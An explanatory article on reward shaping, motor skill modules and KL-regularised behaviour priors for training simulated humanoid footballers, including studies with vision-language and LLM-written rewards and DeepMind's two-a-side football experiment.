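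Some of this robustness may come from Jeon and colleagues' change to the formula. They found that discounting the potential made training unstable, so they set γ to 1 in the shaping term but kept it at 0.99 in the rest of the algorithm. The potentials then no longer cancel completely. Over a long episode, the remainder is equivalent to adding the potential as a direct reward at one hundredth of its weight. Even at ten times the usual weights, this reward was at most a tenth as strong as the ordinary direct rewards, so it couldn't distort the robot's posture much.

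### Potentials learned during training

The best potential for a state is usually the return that the best policy would earn from it, but a designer who already knew that return would have little need to train an agent. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the agent's current estimate of this return, multiplied by a constant, so the potential changes as the agent learns. The method requires changing only one line of code in a standard algorithm.

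Adamczyk and colleagues tested their shaping method on 40 Atari video games. Scores rose by more than 10% in 21 games, more than doubling in five of them, and fell in six. Part of the gain may be luck, because they picked the best of six values of the method's constant for each game, with only five runs per value. Their proof of convergence holds only when the constant is below about 0.005 at a discount factor of 0.99, but the best value overall was about 2.

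This method is little help to an agent that has never earned a reward, because its estimates contain no information about the task yet. An untrained footballer would need another source of guidance.

In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) derive the potential from a vision-language model, which can interpret both images and text. During training, the model compares pairs of images of a simulated robot arm and picks the one that looks closer to a goal described in words. A smaller network learns a score from these choices, and this score serves as the potential. Reaching the goal earns 1, so Müller and Kudenko cap the potential at 0.9 to avoid penalising the final step.

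The vision-language models were small and often wrong. Their accuracy on seven tasks, such as opening a window or a microwave, ranged from 47.7% to 75.3%, compared with 49.5% for always choosing the same image. In some tasks, one model chose the second image at least 80% of the time, regardless of the order in which the images were shown. Even so, agents with this shaping learned faster on all seven tasks than agents with only the sparse reward. The improvement was slight on the two tasks where the models' accuracy was no better than chance.

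Müller and Kudenko also tried an existing method that adds scores learned from such comparisons directly to the reward. It helped on two of the five tasks in their main comparison but interfered with learning a good policy on the other three. The two methods used similar labels and differed mainly in how they turned those labels into reward, so this is good evidence that the potential form is useful in practice.

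Another test replaced the vision-language model with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate. Learning improved clearly once at least 60% of the answers were right. When every answer was wrong, agents did worse at first than agents trained without shaping, but they still learned the task eventually. These were robot-arm tasks, though, and none required the robot to balance.

### Shaping rewards written by language models

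Language models can also write the shaping reward as code. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, gave a language model a description of a task and trained an agent on the reward the model wrote. These rewards aren't potential-based, so they can change which policy is best.

In one task, the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on an eight-by-eight grid. One generated reward gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. Much like the bicycle nearly three decades earlier, the agent went in circles to collect the reward, and it reached the goal only about 5% of the time.

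Wang and colleagues then let the language model revise its code up to three times. After each short training run, the model received the results, along with a warning if they matched a known type of failure, such as high reward with little success. The table shows how often agents succeeded on five of the nine grid tasks, averaged over ten runs.

| Task | No shaping | Written once | Revised | Written by a person |
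|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door, 8×8 grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| Key in a corridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Crossing a gap in lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| Moving a ball, then unlocking a door | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Shaping helped most where the task had clear stages that the code could reward. In the lava and four-room tasks, agents did best without shaping, and nothing worked on the last task. On the eight-by-eight grid, almost all the variation came from the reward code. Repeated training runs with the same code had a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, compared with 47.5 for runs with different versions of the code.

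The improvement from revision is less certain than it appears in the table, because the model also received general advice about common failures when it revised its code. For a fairer comparison, Wang and colleagues gave the model the same advice before its first attempt. On the eight-by-eight grid, Claude Opus 5 then achieved 91.1% on its first attempt and 99.9% after revision, while DeepSeek V4 Pro achieved 99.5% and 99.6%. Across three language models and two tasks, none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so good instructions at the start may matter more than feedback afterwards.

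The method did not reliably help simulated robots move. Wang and colleagues tested it on Hopper, a one-legged robot that already earns a dense reward for moving forward and staying up. The automatic check flagged reward hacking when reward was high and the success rate was low. Hopper has no definition of success, so its success rate was always zero and the check raised a warning after every run. The language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. With 1,600 training episodes in total in each case, Hopper scored 882 with its ordinary reward and 525 with the revised ones. A corrected check stopped the false warnings but did not reliably improve results on Hopper or on a simulated two-legged runner.

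## Skill modules that replace raw joint control

Shaping changes which movements earn reward, but the agent still has to discover those movements by varying its joint commands. A designer can instead have the agent pick a short list of numbers, called a code, at each step, and a motor module turns the code into commands for every joint. The module is a network already trained on recordings of human movement, and it stays fixed while the agent learns its task.

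DeepMind's simulated footballers chose codes that a skill module turned into joint positions. The module helped because most of the codes they were likely to try produced movements a person might make, unlike most combinations of joint positions. It didn't give them fewer numbers to choose, since each code had 60 numbers and their bodies had 56 joints.

### Building the footballers' module

The footballers' module is a neural probabilistic motor primitive. In *Neural probabilistic motor primitives for humanoid control*, Merel, Hasenclever and colleagues (2018) built this kind of module from 2,707 short clips of everyday movement. Liu and colleagues built theirs from about 1 hour and 45 minutes of recordings, counting each player separately, of people acting out football scenes. The recordings tracked the players' bodies but not the ball. Liu and colleagues fitted the movements to their simulated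 body and cut them into 1,245 snippets of 4 to 8 seconds.

A recording shows how the limbs moved, but not which commands would make a simulated body move the same way. Liu and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to train a separate tracking policy for each clip, with a reward for matching the recording. Tracking is much easier to learn than football because the reward comes at every step. Merel and colleagues also started episodes at random points in the clip, so an agent could practise the middle of a run before it had learned to start one.

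Liu and colleagues then ran each tracking policy many times with random noise added to its commands. At each step, they recorded the body's state and the command the policy would have given without the noise. These records show how to correct small errors as well as how to perform the movement. Finally, they distilled all 1,245 policies into one network.

### The training objective

The network consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder receives the previous code and a short stretch of the upcoming movement, and outputs a probability distribution over the next code. The decoder receives the code and the body's current state, and outputs joint commands. The decoder gets no other information about where the movement is heading, so the code acts as a bottleneck.

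Training adjusts both halves to maximise the average of

Σ [ log π(aₜ | xₜ, zₜ) + β ( log p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁) − log q(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, xₜ₊₁ … xₜ₊ₖ) ) ]

over codes drawn from the encoder. Here aₜ is the tracking policy's command at step t, xₜ is the body's state and zₜ is the code. The sum runs over all the steps of a recorded run.

The first term is the log-probability that the decoder, π, gives to the tracking policy's command. Raising it makes the decoder reproduce the recorded movement.

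The other two terms compare the encoder, q, with a simple guess, p, about what the next code will be. On average, together they equal the negative KL divergence of the encoder's distribution from the guess. The code therefore incurs a penalty for carrying information about the upcoming movement, and β sets the penalty per nat.

In Merel and colleagues' version, the guess for each number in the code is

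zₜ = 0.95 zₜ₋₁ + 0.31 ε

where ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Codes are therefore expected to change gradually. With these values and the footballers' 30-millisecond steps, the correlation between codes halves about every 0.4 seconds.

If the encoder shifts one number by 0.31 from its expected value without changing the spread, the divergence is 0.5 nats. Doubling the shift raises the divergence to 2 nats. With β at 0.1, the penalties are 0.05 and 0.2, so a shift is worthwhile only if it improves the first term by more than its penalty.

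Without this penalty, the encoder could give each snippet its own remote cluster of codes, and the decoder would never train on the gaps between them. The penalty packs the codes together around zero, so the decoder trains on most of the codes a new agent is likely to try. Of the values Merel and colleagues compared, a β of 0.1 reproduced the clips best. Results got worse when they cut the code to 20 numbers or removed the link between successive codes.

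After training the encoder and decoder, Liu and colleagues froze the decoder and replaced the encoder with the football policy, which chose the codes. The learning algorithm stayed the same, except that it used the code in place of the action.

### Why random codes work better than random joint commands

*ASE* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of exploration using a different motor module and a humanoid with a sword and shield. The character usually fell after a few steps when given random joint commands, but moved around in varied and structured ways when given random codes.

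Adding random noise to the code changes which movement the body makes, while the decoder still coordinates the joints. The agent therefore doesn't have to find that coordination by chance, as it would if the noise were added to the joint commands and disturbed each joint separately.

The decoder also responds to the body's state at every step, so it can correct a stumble even if the code doesn't change. Merel and colleagues tested this by converting clips into sequences of codes and playing them back without adjustment. The simulated body could perform the movements even with some noise in the codes. A fixed sequence of joint commands almost always failed after a tiny disturbance, although a backflip nearly worked because the feet touch the ground so little.

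A module can also let the agent make fewer decisions. Peng and colleagues' agent chose six codes a second, while the module issued 30 joint commands a second. On the chain of steps described earlier, one second of movement would then take 64 episodes instead of about a billion. The footballers chose a new code at every step, so they didn't get this benefit.

Better exploration matters most at the start of training. A module should make early attempts at walking succeed more often, as the agent in the crawling example needed. Merel and colleagues trained a humanoid to run to a target that kept moving to new places, with only a sparse reward. With modules trained at a larger β, the humanoid fell less at first, learned faster and reached higher final scores than with one trained at a β of 0.001. This fits the explanation, although a larger β also changes the module in other ways.

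### AMP, ASE and PULSE

Designers can also use recorded movement without a module. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, let the policy choose joint positions directly and added a reward for human-like style. (AMP stands for adversarial motion priors.) A second network, the discriminator, learns to output 1 for pairs of successive body states from the recordings and −1 for pairs from the agent. If its output is D, the style reward is

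max(0, 1 − 0.25(D − 1)²)

The style reward is 1 when the discriminator scores a movement like a recording, 0.75 when its score D is 0, and 0 when D is −1. The style and task rewards had equal weight in the total reward.

An untrained AMP agent still flails and falls, because AMP changes the reward but not the action space. The style reward is a dense shaping reward that is not potential-based, so it can change which policy is best, as intended. This reward may not be the only reason the characters stayed upright, because most tasks also ended the episode if anything but the feet touched the ground.

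AMP has its own local optima. A character that was supposed to copy a front flip learned to shuffle forwards instead, which avoided a fall. When Peng and colleagues removed velocities from the discriminator's input, a character that should have rolled tended to hold a fixed pose on the ground. Given many different clips, an AMP agent may also copy only a few of them, which is called mode collapse.

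Peng and colleagues compared AMP with agents that used a motor module. The agents with the module learned new tasks faster because they explored in a more structured way, but training the module beforehand took 300 million steps. These agents also sometimes moved unnaturally, because a policy can choose codes that rarely occurred in the module's training.

ASE (adversarial skill embeddings), from the 2022 study, trains a module with a discriminator that rewards human-like movement. The module also earns reward when another network can work out from the movement which code the module was given, which pushes different codes to produce different movements. All codes lie on the surface of a sphere, so a policy can't choose one far outside the range that the module trained on.

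Peng and colleagues trained the ASE module on about 30 minutes of recordings. Training took roughly ten years of simulated time, or ten days on one graphics processor. When they removed the reward for distinct movements and a related term for diversity, a large share of random codes made the character stand idle, and the average score for knocking over a target with the sword fell from 0.82 to 0.21.

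Policies trained from scratch beat ASE on four of the five tasks, often with frantic movements that no person would make. They scored well because the rewards didn't depend on how natural the movement was, so they were not stuck in a poor local optimum. On the fifth task, reaching a point with the sword, ASE scored 0.75 and training from scratch scored 0.56.

PULSE, from *Universal Humanoid Motion Representations for Physics-Based Control* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2023), is closer to the footballers' module. Luo and colleagues first trained one policy to imitate about 40 hours of recorded movement, then distilled it into an encoder and a decoder. The main difference is that the footballers' module predicts the next code from the previous code alone, while PULSE has a third network that predicts it from the body's current pose and velocity. This network can therefore predict suitable codes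 both for someone standing still and for someone in the middle of a flip, who need very different ones.

A new policy then chooses only a correction, which PULSE adds to the suggested code before decoding it. If the correction is zero, the body makes a movement that usually follows from its current pose. Performance dropped significantly when Luo and colleagues had the policy choose the whole code instead.

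A prior that suggests actions based on the current pose can also narrow exploration. *A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* (2026) extends PULSE to a simulated rat and notes that random codes tend to keep the body in its starting behaviour. A footballer lying on the ground might therefore mostly try other lying positions. The rodent model adds a second prior that produces realistic switches between behaviours.

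| Design | What the agent chooses | What favours human-like movement |
|---|---|---|
| Footballers' module | A code of 60 numbers | A fixed decoder that copies tracking policies |
| AMP | Joint positions | A reward for resembling the recordings |
| ASE | A code on a sphere | A fixed module trained with a discriminator |
| PULSE | A correction to a suggested code | A fixed decoder, and suggestions based on the body's state |

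Humanoid-robot researchers were using both AMP and PULSE in 2026. In *PRIOR*, Han, He and colleagues (2026) call adversarial motion priors the prevailing way to give a robot a particular gait, but criticise these priors for mode collapse and sensitivity to settings, especially on difficult terrain where the robot has to depart from the recordings. Their method blends recorded walking cycles to suit the commanded speed and rewards the robot for staying close to the result, without using a discriminator.

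*Playing Soccer Like Humans Do* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) followed PULSE to teach a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to move, dribble, trap and kick. They built the module from about 2.5 hours of human football, after discarding movements that the robot's motors couldn't reproduce. The football policy then explored only by varying the correction to the code, not the 29 joint commands directly, and a penalty discouraged large corrections. Shao and colleagues used AMP and ASE only for comparison, and both did badly at some of the ball skills.

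### A module sets no goal

A motor module makes plausible movement likely over the next fraction of a second, but it doesn't direct a player toward the ball or determine how one movement should follow another. In the ASE study, policies that switched codes too abruptly made the character jitter, so Peng and colleagues kept the discriminator's style reward while training on new tasks.

A module can also produce movements that its encoder rarely triggers. Merel and colleagues took clips on which their module did less than half as well as the original tracking policy, and searched directly for better codes. The median score rose from 43% to 78% of the tracking policy's. A reinforcement-learning agent also searches the codes directly, so it may find movements that the module seldom produced when copying recordings, whether they are useful or merely easy.

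Some of those movements will be on the ground. Of the footballers' 1,245 snippets, 100 showed goalkeepers diving or players making slide tackles or getting back up. Liu and colleagues expected these to help the simulated players recover from falls. The snippets probably also made rolling easier to discover, and some simulated players with the module did end up rolling. An agent may not need recordings of a roll to learn one. When Peng and colleagues gave AMP clips of people getting up, a character that fell forwards learned to tuck into a roll, which none of those clips showed.

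Leaving out the snippets of movement on the ground might make rolling less likely, but the players would lose their examples of getting up. ASE suggests a way around this. None of its recordings showed anyone getting up, but its module learned to do so because 10% of its training episodes started from a fallen pose. However, the module doesn't give a player that can get up any incentive to run instead of staying down.

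## Behaviour priors learned on simpler tasks

One way to get a simulated footballer to run is to train it first on a task where little else earns reward. Liu and colleagues trained players on four simple drills. They distilled what the players learned in each drill into a behaviour prior (a "drill prior"), then penalised new players in the full game for deviating from these priors.

### Training an expert on each drill

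Each drill had one player and no opponents. In the table, d is the distance to the target, measured from the player in the follow drill and from the ball in the dribble and kick-to-target drills.

| Drill | Task | Main reward | What the prior later receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | Stay close to a moving target | e^(−d/2) | Body only |
| Dribble | Keep the ball close to a moving target | e^(−d/2) | Body and ball |
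| Shoot | Score with at most three touches | Scoring | Body and ball |
| Kick-to-target | Get the ball to a distant fixed target within two to six seconds | e^(−d/5) | Body and ball |

In the follow drill, a player receives a reward of 0.14 per step when it is 4 metres from the target and 0.61 when it is 1 metre away, so any move closer raises its reward. Liu and colleagues also added shaping rewards to the ball drills, such as one for speed towards the ball. They trained a population of players on each drill for 5 billion steps, except for the follow drill, which was the easiest and took 2.5 billion. The best player from each population became the expert for that drill.

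The drill players used the same motor module as the footballers, so they could have learned to roll too. But they had less incentive to roll than players in a match, probably because a rolling player would soon fall behind a moving target and lose most of its reward.

### Hiding the target from the prior

An expert dribbler is of little use in a match because it follows a moving target that doesn't exist there. Liu and colleagues therefore distilled each expert into a prior, a second network that received only information available in a match. They also withheld the goal's position from the shoot prior so that it would learn to kick in general, not only towards a goal.

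Distillation works from recordings of the expert doing its drill. At each recorded step, the expert gives a probability distribution over codes for the motor module, and training adjusts the prior to minimise

D(expert ‖ prior)

Suppose the expert always starts its turn from the same body position, and turns left in half of the recordings and right in the other half, depending on where the target is. The prior gets the same input in both cases, so it fits the recordings best by giving each turn a probability of one half. The expert keeps its balance and keeps the ball near its feet wherever the target is, so the prior learns to do both with high probability.

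Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019), in *Information Asymmetry in KL-Regularized RL*, derived the general rule that the best prior is the average of the policy's behaviour over all situations in which the prior receives the same information, weighted by how often each situation occurs. This averages out the differences in behaviour that depend on information hidden from the prior.

When Liu and colleagues ran the dribble prior in the dribble drill, it dribbled much like the expert but did not stay close to the target.

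### The penalty for departing from the prior

In the full game, a new policy starts with random network weights and learns to maximise its return minus a penalty. In simplified form, the objective is

J = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ] − λ E[ Σ D( π(· | sₜ) ‖ μ(· | oₜ) ) ]

Here E is an average over episodes, π is the new policy and μ is the prior. The policy receives everything the player observes, sₜ, while the prior receives only part of it, oₜ. λ (lambda) sets the penalty for each nat of divergence. At λ = 0 this is ordinary reinforcement learning, and with a very large λ the policy copies the prior. Training with this kind of objective is called KL-regularised reinforcement learning.

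Liu and colleagues measured the divergence on the codes rather than the joint commands. Since the policy and the priors use the same fixed motor module, similar codes in the same situation produce similar movements. Shifting one of a code's 60 numbers by half a standard deviation adds 0.125 nats to the divergence, so shifting all 60 by that much adds 7.5 nats.

The policy gets a fairly small penalty for using only some of the movements the prior allows. If a prior dribbles in each of eight directions equally often, a player that always dribbles in one direction has a divergence from the prior of ln 8, or about 2.1 nats. The divergence is much larger for a player that rolls, which the prior almost never does.

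Liu and colleagues tuned λ and the weights of the shaping rewards automatically, using population-based training. This method repeatedly replaces the weakest player's network with a copy of another player's and randomly changes its training settings, including these.

### Crawling or walking, with a prior

For a fixed prior, the best policy has a simple form, which Tirumala, Noh and colleagues (2019) give in *Exploiting Hierarchy for Learning and Transfer in KL-regularized RL*. The probability of each action is proportional to

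prior probability × exp(value / λ)

where the value is the return to expect from the action, including any later penalties. If each choice stands alone, the value is just the immediate reward.

In the earlier example, crawling earns 0.3 per second and trying to walk earns 0.05 on average, because only 5% of attempts succeed. Suppose that the prior gives walking a probability of 0.9 and that λ is 0.5. Then

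walking: 0.9 × exp(0.05/0.5) = 0.995

crawling: 0.1 × exp(0.3/0.5) = 0.182

Dividing 0.995 by the sum of the two gives 0.85, so the agent tries to walk about 85% of the time, even though crawling earns six times as much.

At first, the agent earns about 0.09 reward per second by trying to walk, when it could earn 0.3 by crawling, but it gets the practice it needs to improve. Without the penalty, it stopped trying to walk long before the 10,000 attempts it needed to reach a 30% success rate, where walking starts to earn more than crawling.

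The table shows how long this takes with different priors and values of λ if the agent always follows the best policy for its current skill.

| Prior probability of walking | λ | Time spent trying to walk at first | Practice needed to reach 30% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 85% | 3.2 hours |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 38% | 6.4 hours |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 6% | 11.9 hours |

When λ is small, the prior has little influence as long as walking earns much less than crawling. Once walking succeeds 30% of the time, it earns the same as crawling, and the agent walks 90% of the time, exactly as often as the prior does. If walking's success rate later reaches 90%, an agent with a λ of 0.5 walks 97% of the time.

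Penalising departures from an even prior amounts to rewarding the agent for behaving randomly, a standard technique called entropy regularisation. In the second row, it works nearly as well as a prior that favours walking because the example treats walking as a single ready-made option. A real body has to put walking together from joint commands, and an even prior over joint commands almost never produces a step. If it produced an attempt at walking once in a million tries, the same calculation would give about 400 years of practice.

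The example also leaves out two ways a drill prior helps a footballer. The prior comes from an expert that can already run, so a policy that moves towards it succeeds far more often than 5% of the time. The penalty also gives an untrained policy something to learn from at every step, before it has earned any reward.

### Combining several priors

A footballer has to run at one moment and kick at the next, so no single drill prior suits the whole match. Liu and colleagues combined the four into a mixture,

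β₁μ₁ + β₂μ₂ + β₃μ₃ + β₄μ₄

where the weights β add up to 1. Drawing an action from the mixture is like picking one prior at random, according to the weights, and then acting as it would.

For any action, the mixture's probability is at least βᵢμᵢ, because the other three terms can't be negative. Replacing the whole mixture by one of its terms can therefore only increase the divergence, which gives

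D(π ‖ mixture) ≤ D(π ‖ μᵢ) − ln βᵢ

This holds for every prior, so the divergence is never more than the smallest of the four values on the right. With equal weights, a player whose movements exactly match one drill prior has a divergence of at most −ln 0.25, or about 1.39 nats, at that step, however far it is from the other three. If the matching prior's weight is only 0.1, the limit is 2.30 nats.

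Averaging four separate penalties would work much worse. If a player kicks exactly as the shoot prior would, and this kick is 20 nats from each of the other three priors, the average divergence is 15 nats. The player would therefore do better to compromise between kicking, running and dribbling, and would probably do none of them well.

A prior that can represent only one kind of action has a similar problem. Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues (2020), in *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent whose correct action is left (−1) or right (+1) depending on whether a light is on. A prior that doesn't take the light as an input and is limited to a single bell curve will centre it on 0, which is never the correct action.

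### Distral

Liu and colleagues based their drill priors on *Distral* (Teh, Bapst and colleagues, 2017), an earlier DeepMind method for learning several tasks at once. In Distral, each task has its own policy. Training distils these policies into one shared policy and penalises each of them for departing from it, so what an agent learns in one task can guide it in the others. The main difference is that the football priors come from drills the players finished beforehand and stay fixed during the game.

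In one demonstration, Teh and colleagues used two rooms joined by a corridor and put the goal in a different place in each task. The shared policy received the agent's position and previous move but not the goal. In the corridor, it learned to keep going in the same direction. This saves a lot of time in a new task, because an agent that moves at random needs about 100 moves to get through a corridor of 10 squares.

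Learning the tasks together can itself create a local optimum. If one task is much easier than the rest, the agent solves it first, and the shared policy comes to resemble that solution. The penalty then pulls every other policy towards it before any of them has found a reward. Teh and colleagues therefore added entropy regularisation to keep the policies exploring. In a set of eight three-dimensional mazes, the versions without it learned faster but reached lower final scores.

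In the mazes, all versions of Distral learned faster and finished with higher scores than three comparison methods. Two of these methods, which shared a network between tasks, also failed outright in some runs. A shared prior can only help with behaviour that the tasks have in common, and on eight laser-tag games, which differed from each other much more than the mazes did, Distral was not significantly better than training a separate agent for each game.

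The KL divergence can also be too strict. *Distill Knowledge in Multi-task Reinforcement Learning with Optimal-Transport Regularization* (2023) points out that *Distral*'s penalty grows towards infinity for actions the shared policy never takes. The paper instead uses optimal transport, which measures how much probability has to move and how far, so an action only slightly different from those the shared policy takes incurs only a small penalty.

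### Which information to hide

Designers have to choose which of the policy's inputs to withhold from the prior. If the prior receives all of them and the two learn together, it can copy the policy, and the penalty for deviating from the prior no longer encourages the agent to reuse behaviour across situations. But a prior that receives too little information can't represent anything useful.

Galashov and colleagues tested this with three simulated bodies: a jumping ball with 3 actuators, a four-legged walker with 8 and a humanoid with 21. They trained the prior alongside the policy. For comparison, they trained agents with ordinary entropy regularisation and tuned the settings separately for each task. They ran each version five times.

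A prior that received only the state of the body gave the largest improvement in most tasks. It clearly sped up learning when the reward was sparse and the body was complicated, as when the humanoid had to reach a target that kept moving to new places or the four-legged walker had to collect apples in a maze. How to walk depends mostly on the body's current state and much less on where the agent is going, so the prior loses little by not seeing the destination.

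Galashov and colleagues also measured the divergence between policy and prior as the four-legged walker moved from target to target. The divergence was low between targets and rose sharply near each one, where the walker had to stop and turn. The agent therefore departed from the prior mainly where it needed the information hidden from the prior.

Only one task gave the prior information about more than the body. In it, the four-legged walker had to push a box to one target and then walk to another. It earned a reward of 10 for each part and a bonus of 50 for doing both. Tirumala and colleagues found that most agents got stuck in a local optimum, where they learned the easier part, walking to their own target, but never discovered the reward for moving the box.

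Agents learned fastest with a prior that received the state of the body and the position of the box. To find out why, Tirumala and colleagues ran each of several priors by itself. The prior that received only the body's state wandered in no particular direction. The one that also received the box's position walked up to the box and pushed it, so an agent close to this prior was likely to come across the reward for moving the box. A prior that received the positions of the targets but not the box walked towards the targets, which an agent in the local optimum already did.

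A useful prior therefore has to include the behaviour the agent would otherwise fail to discover. This fits the football work of Liu and colleagues, who gave three of their priors the position of the ball. A prior without it could not have encouraged a player to kick.

### When a prior speeds up learning

Priors made little or no difference to Galashov and colleagues' agents when the reward was dense or the body was simple. Even a prior trained in advance gave no noticeable gain with a dense reward. This seems to conflict with the football results, because Liu and colleagues' players trained without drill priors still rolled or dived on the ball, even though they received dense shaping rewards.

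The rules of the tasks may explain the difference. In both of Galashov and colleagues' dense tasks, the episode ended if the humanoid's head dropped below about 0.9 metres, so it couldn't earn reward by rolling. The dense rewards also specified almost exactly what the agent had to do, such as moving in a given direction at a given speed. In football, by contrast, an agent can carry on playing after a fall, and speed towards the ball is only a small part of the game.

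Whether a prior helps also depends on the number of possible actions. Galashov and colleagues trained agents on 30 tasks in a three-dimensional game world with 648 possible actions. One of their priors received no information and learned only how often the agent took each action. It gave moving forward a probability of about 70% and moving backward about 10%. Agents with this prior did better than agents whose prior gave all 648 actions equal probability. The learned prior gave no benefit with a much smaller, hand-picked set of actions, presumably because that set already favoured moving forward.

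A prior learned on one task can also help with another, and it helps more if the tasks are similar. Galashov and colleagues used pretrained priors on a task that required pushing a box and then walking to a target. A prior from a walking task sped up learning. A prior from a simpler box-pushing task sped it up more, and it helped most when it also received the box's position.

A prior's design affects which habits it can transfer. Tirumala and colleagues trained an agent to visit targets in various orders, some more common than others, then moved it to a harder task that rewarded one particular order. A prior with a memory of earlier steps had learned which orders were common. Without further training, it scored an average of 82 on the new task, while a prior without memory scored 34. Agents trained with either prior learned the new task much faster than agents without one, and memory helped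 further. However, the rewarded order was fairly common in the first task, so the test favoured priors that had learned the common orders.

A poor prior can slow learning. Tirumala and colleagues trained agents to push two boxes together, using priors from an earlier task with two boxes. One type of prior made learning slower than using no prior. Some of these priors came from runs that had done badly on the earlier task, and results improved when the researchers left them out. Liu and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping only the best expert for each drill. They also distilled it four times and kept the copy with the lowest divergence.

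The penalty doesn't rule out any movement completely, so an agent can still learn movements that the prior doesn't produce. Tirumala and colleagues tested this by having a four-legged walker jump over gaps of different lengths, using skills learned from walking to targets. One version of the agent had to use the earlier skill network unchanged, much as the footballers use their motor module. The other had its own skill network and a penalty for departing from the earlier one. The second version scored higher because it learned to jump over all the gaps, while ordinary walking movements were only enough for the small ones.

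### Priors and shaping rewards

The penalty for departing from a prior is itself a kind of shaping reward. Averaged over the policy's actions, it is the same as adding

λ ln μ(a | o) − λ ln π(a | s)

to the reward at each step. The first term favours actions that are likely under the prior, and Teh and colleagues describe it as reward shaping. The second favours less predictable behaviour. The penalty is not potential-based, so it can change which policy is best.

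An agent can't exploit the KL penalty the way the bicycle exploited its reward for riding towards the goal. A KL divergence is never negative, so the penalty can't add to the agent's reward on average, and the agent gains nothing from it by repeating a movement. The risk is that the agent avoids the penalty by copying the prior and ignoring the task. If the penalty's weight λ is too large, a footballer might dribble around without ever trying to score.

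A prior can also describe movements that are hard to express in a formula. A reward for dribbling in a match would have to specify how close the ball should be, how fast the player should move and when it should stop dribbling to shoot. A dribble prior assigns a probability to every code in every situation, and the designer doesn't have to set any of these probabilities by hand.

A mixture of priors can favour different behaviour in different situations. A player can follow one prior while running and another while kicking without a large penalty for either, and it learns for itself when to switch. By contrast, a reward for speed towards the ball applies all the time unless the designer adds a condition, as Liu and colleagues did when they restricted it to the player nearest the ball on each team.

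Liu and colleagues looked for this switching in an hour of play by trained footballers. At each step, they compared the player's distribution over codes with those from the four drills. On average, players were closest to the follow drill. As they prepared to kick with the left foot, they became less like it and more like the shoot, dribble and kick-to-target drills, then returned to their usual pattern after the kick. One would expect this if the priors had guided the players, although any competent kick would probably look more like a kicking drill than like running.

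Priors learned from drills still depend on well-designed rewards. Liu and colleagues wrote a reward for each drill and added shaping rewards to help the players learn it. But it is much easier to reward a player for keeping the ball near a target than to work out how much to reward dribbling in a football match.

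## The simulated humanoid football experiment

Liu and colleagues combined a motor module, drill priors and shaping rewards to train teams of two simulated footballers. They also trained one version without drill priors, one without dense shaping rewards, and one with extra rewards for teamwork. They released the study as a preprint in May 2021, and *Science Robotics* published it in 2022.

### The match and its rewards

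Each player is 1.5 metres tall, and the goals are about 3.1 metres wide. The pitch varies between 400 and 1,400 square metres from match to match. The simulated bodies have realistic masses and limits on joint force, but they never tire. Each player receives numbers that describe its own body, the ball, the goals and the other players, rather than camera images.

The rules are much simpler than in real football. There are no fouls or throw-ins, the ball bounces off the edges of the pitch, and players may use their hands. After a goal, the players and the ball restart in random positions and the match continues. Falling over carries no penalty and doesn't end the match, so a player can stay on the ground for the whole 45-second match.

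The aim is to win the match, which is scored as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. This score comes only once per match and gives players almost no information about how to play, so Liu and colleagues trained them on four other rewards.

| Reward | What earns it |
|---|---|
| Scoring | +1 when the player's team scores |
| Conceding | −1 when the other team scores |
| Velocity to ball | The player's speed towards the ball, if it is the closest player on its team |
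| Ball velocity to goal | The ball's speed towards the centre of the opponents' goal |

The first two rewards are sparse and the last two are dense. Liu and colleagues made the dense rewards short-sighted so that they would be easy to learn from. Neither dense reward directly encourages passing or good positioning.

It is unclear whether the dense rewards can be negative. Liu and colleagues define both as the "magnitude" of a velocity, which could mean that a player loses nothing by running away from the ball. If so, it could earn reward by running back and forth, much like the bicycle that went in circles. The released match code doesn't resolve this, because in a copy on Hugging Face, the match gives rewards only for goals, and a comment suggests that users derive other rewards from statistics in the observations.

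Even a version with negative values would not be potential-based, because it counts the player's movement but not the ball's. Suppose a player kicks the ball 10 metres ahead and runs after it. The player earns reward for the whole run but loses none when the ball rolls away, so it can keep collecting reward this way without scoring. This is often reasonable football, so it may do little harm, but the rewards don't guarantee that the best policy is the one that wins the most matches.

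Anyone repeating the experiment with the released environment also needs to check its settings. According to EnvPool's *DeepMind Control Locomotion*, which documents a reimplementation of the environment, players act every 25 milliseconds, compared with 30 in the study. By default, a ball that leaves the pitch returns to play on the next step instead of bouncing off the edge.

### Population-based training

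The designers had to choose 13 settings for the rewards and drill priors, in addition to others such as the learning rate. Each of the four rewards has a weight and a discount factor, each of the four priors has a weight in the mixture, and one more number sets the overall penalty for departing from the priors.

Liu and colleagues tuned these settings with population-based training. They trained 16 players at once, each with its own network and settings. For each match, they picked two players at random and duplicated each to form a team of two identical players. The players learned from their matches by reinforcement learning.

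From time to time, the weakest player received a copy of a randomly chosen player's network and a mixture of both players' settings, with some random changes. Better networks and settings tended to spread because the weakest player was always the one overwritten.

To find the weakest player, Liu and colleagues kept a table of how often each player beat each of the others, with recent matches counting for more. They then used Nash averaging, which scores every player against the strongest possible mixture of players in the population. Suppose player A beats player B in 80% of their matches, and both always beat the other 14. The strongest mixture is then A alone. A scores 0.5, because it would win half its matches against a copy of itself. B scores 0.2, and the others score 0. B's average win rate against the other 15 players is about 95%, but most of that comes from beating weak opponents,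 and Nash averaging ignores those wins.

The scores depend on winning matches, not on the dense rewards. A player whose settings lead it to chase the ball without ever winning is likely to have its network replaced with a copy of a better player's. Population-based training therefore offers some protection against players that exploit the shaping rewards.

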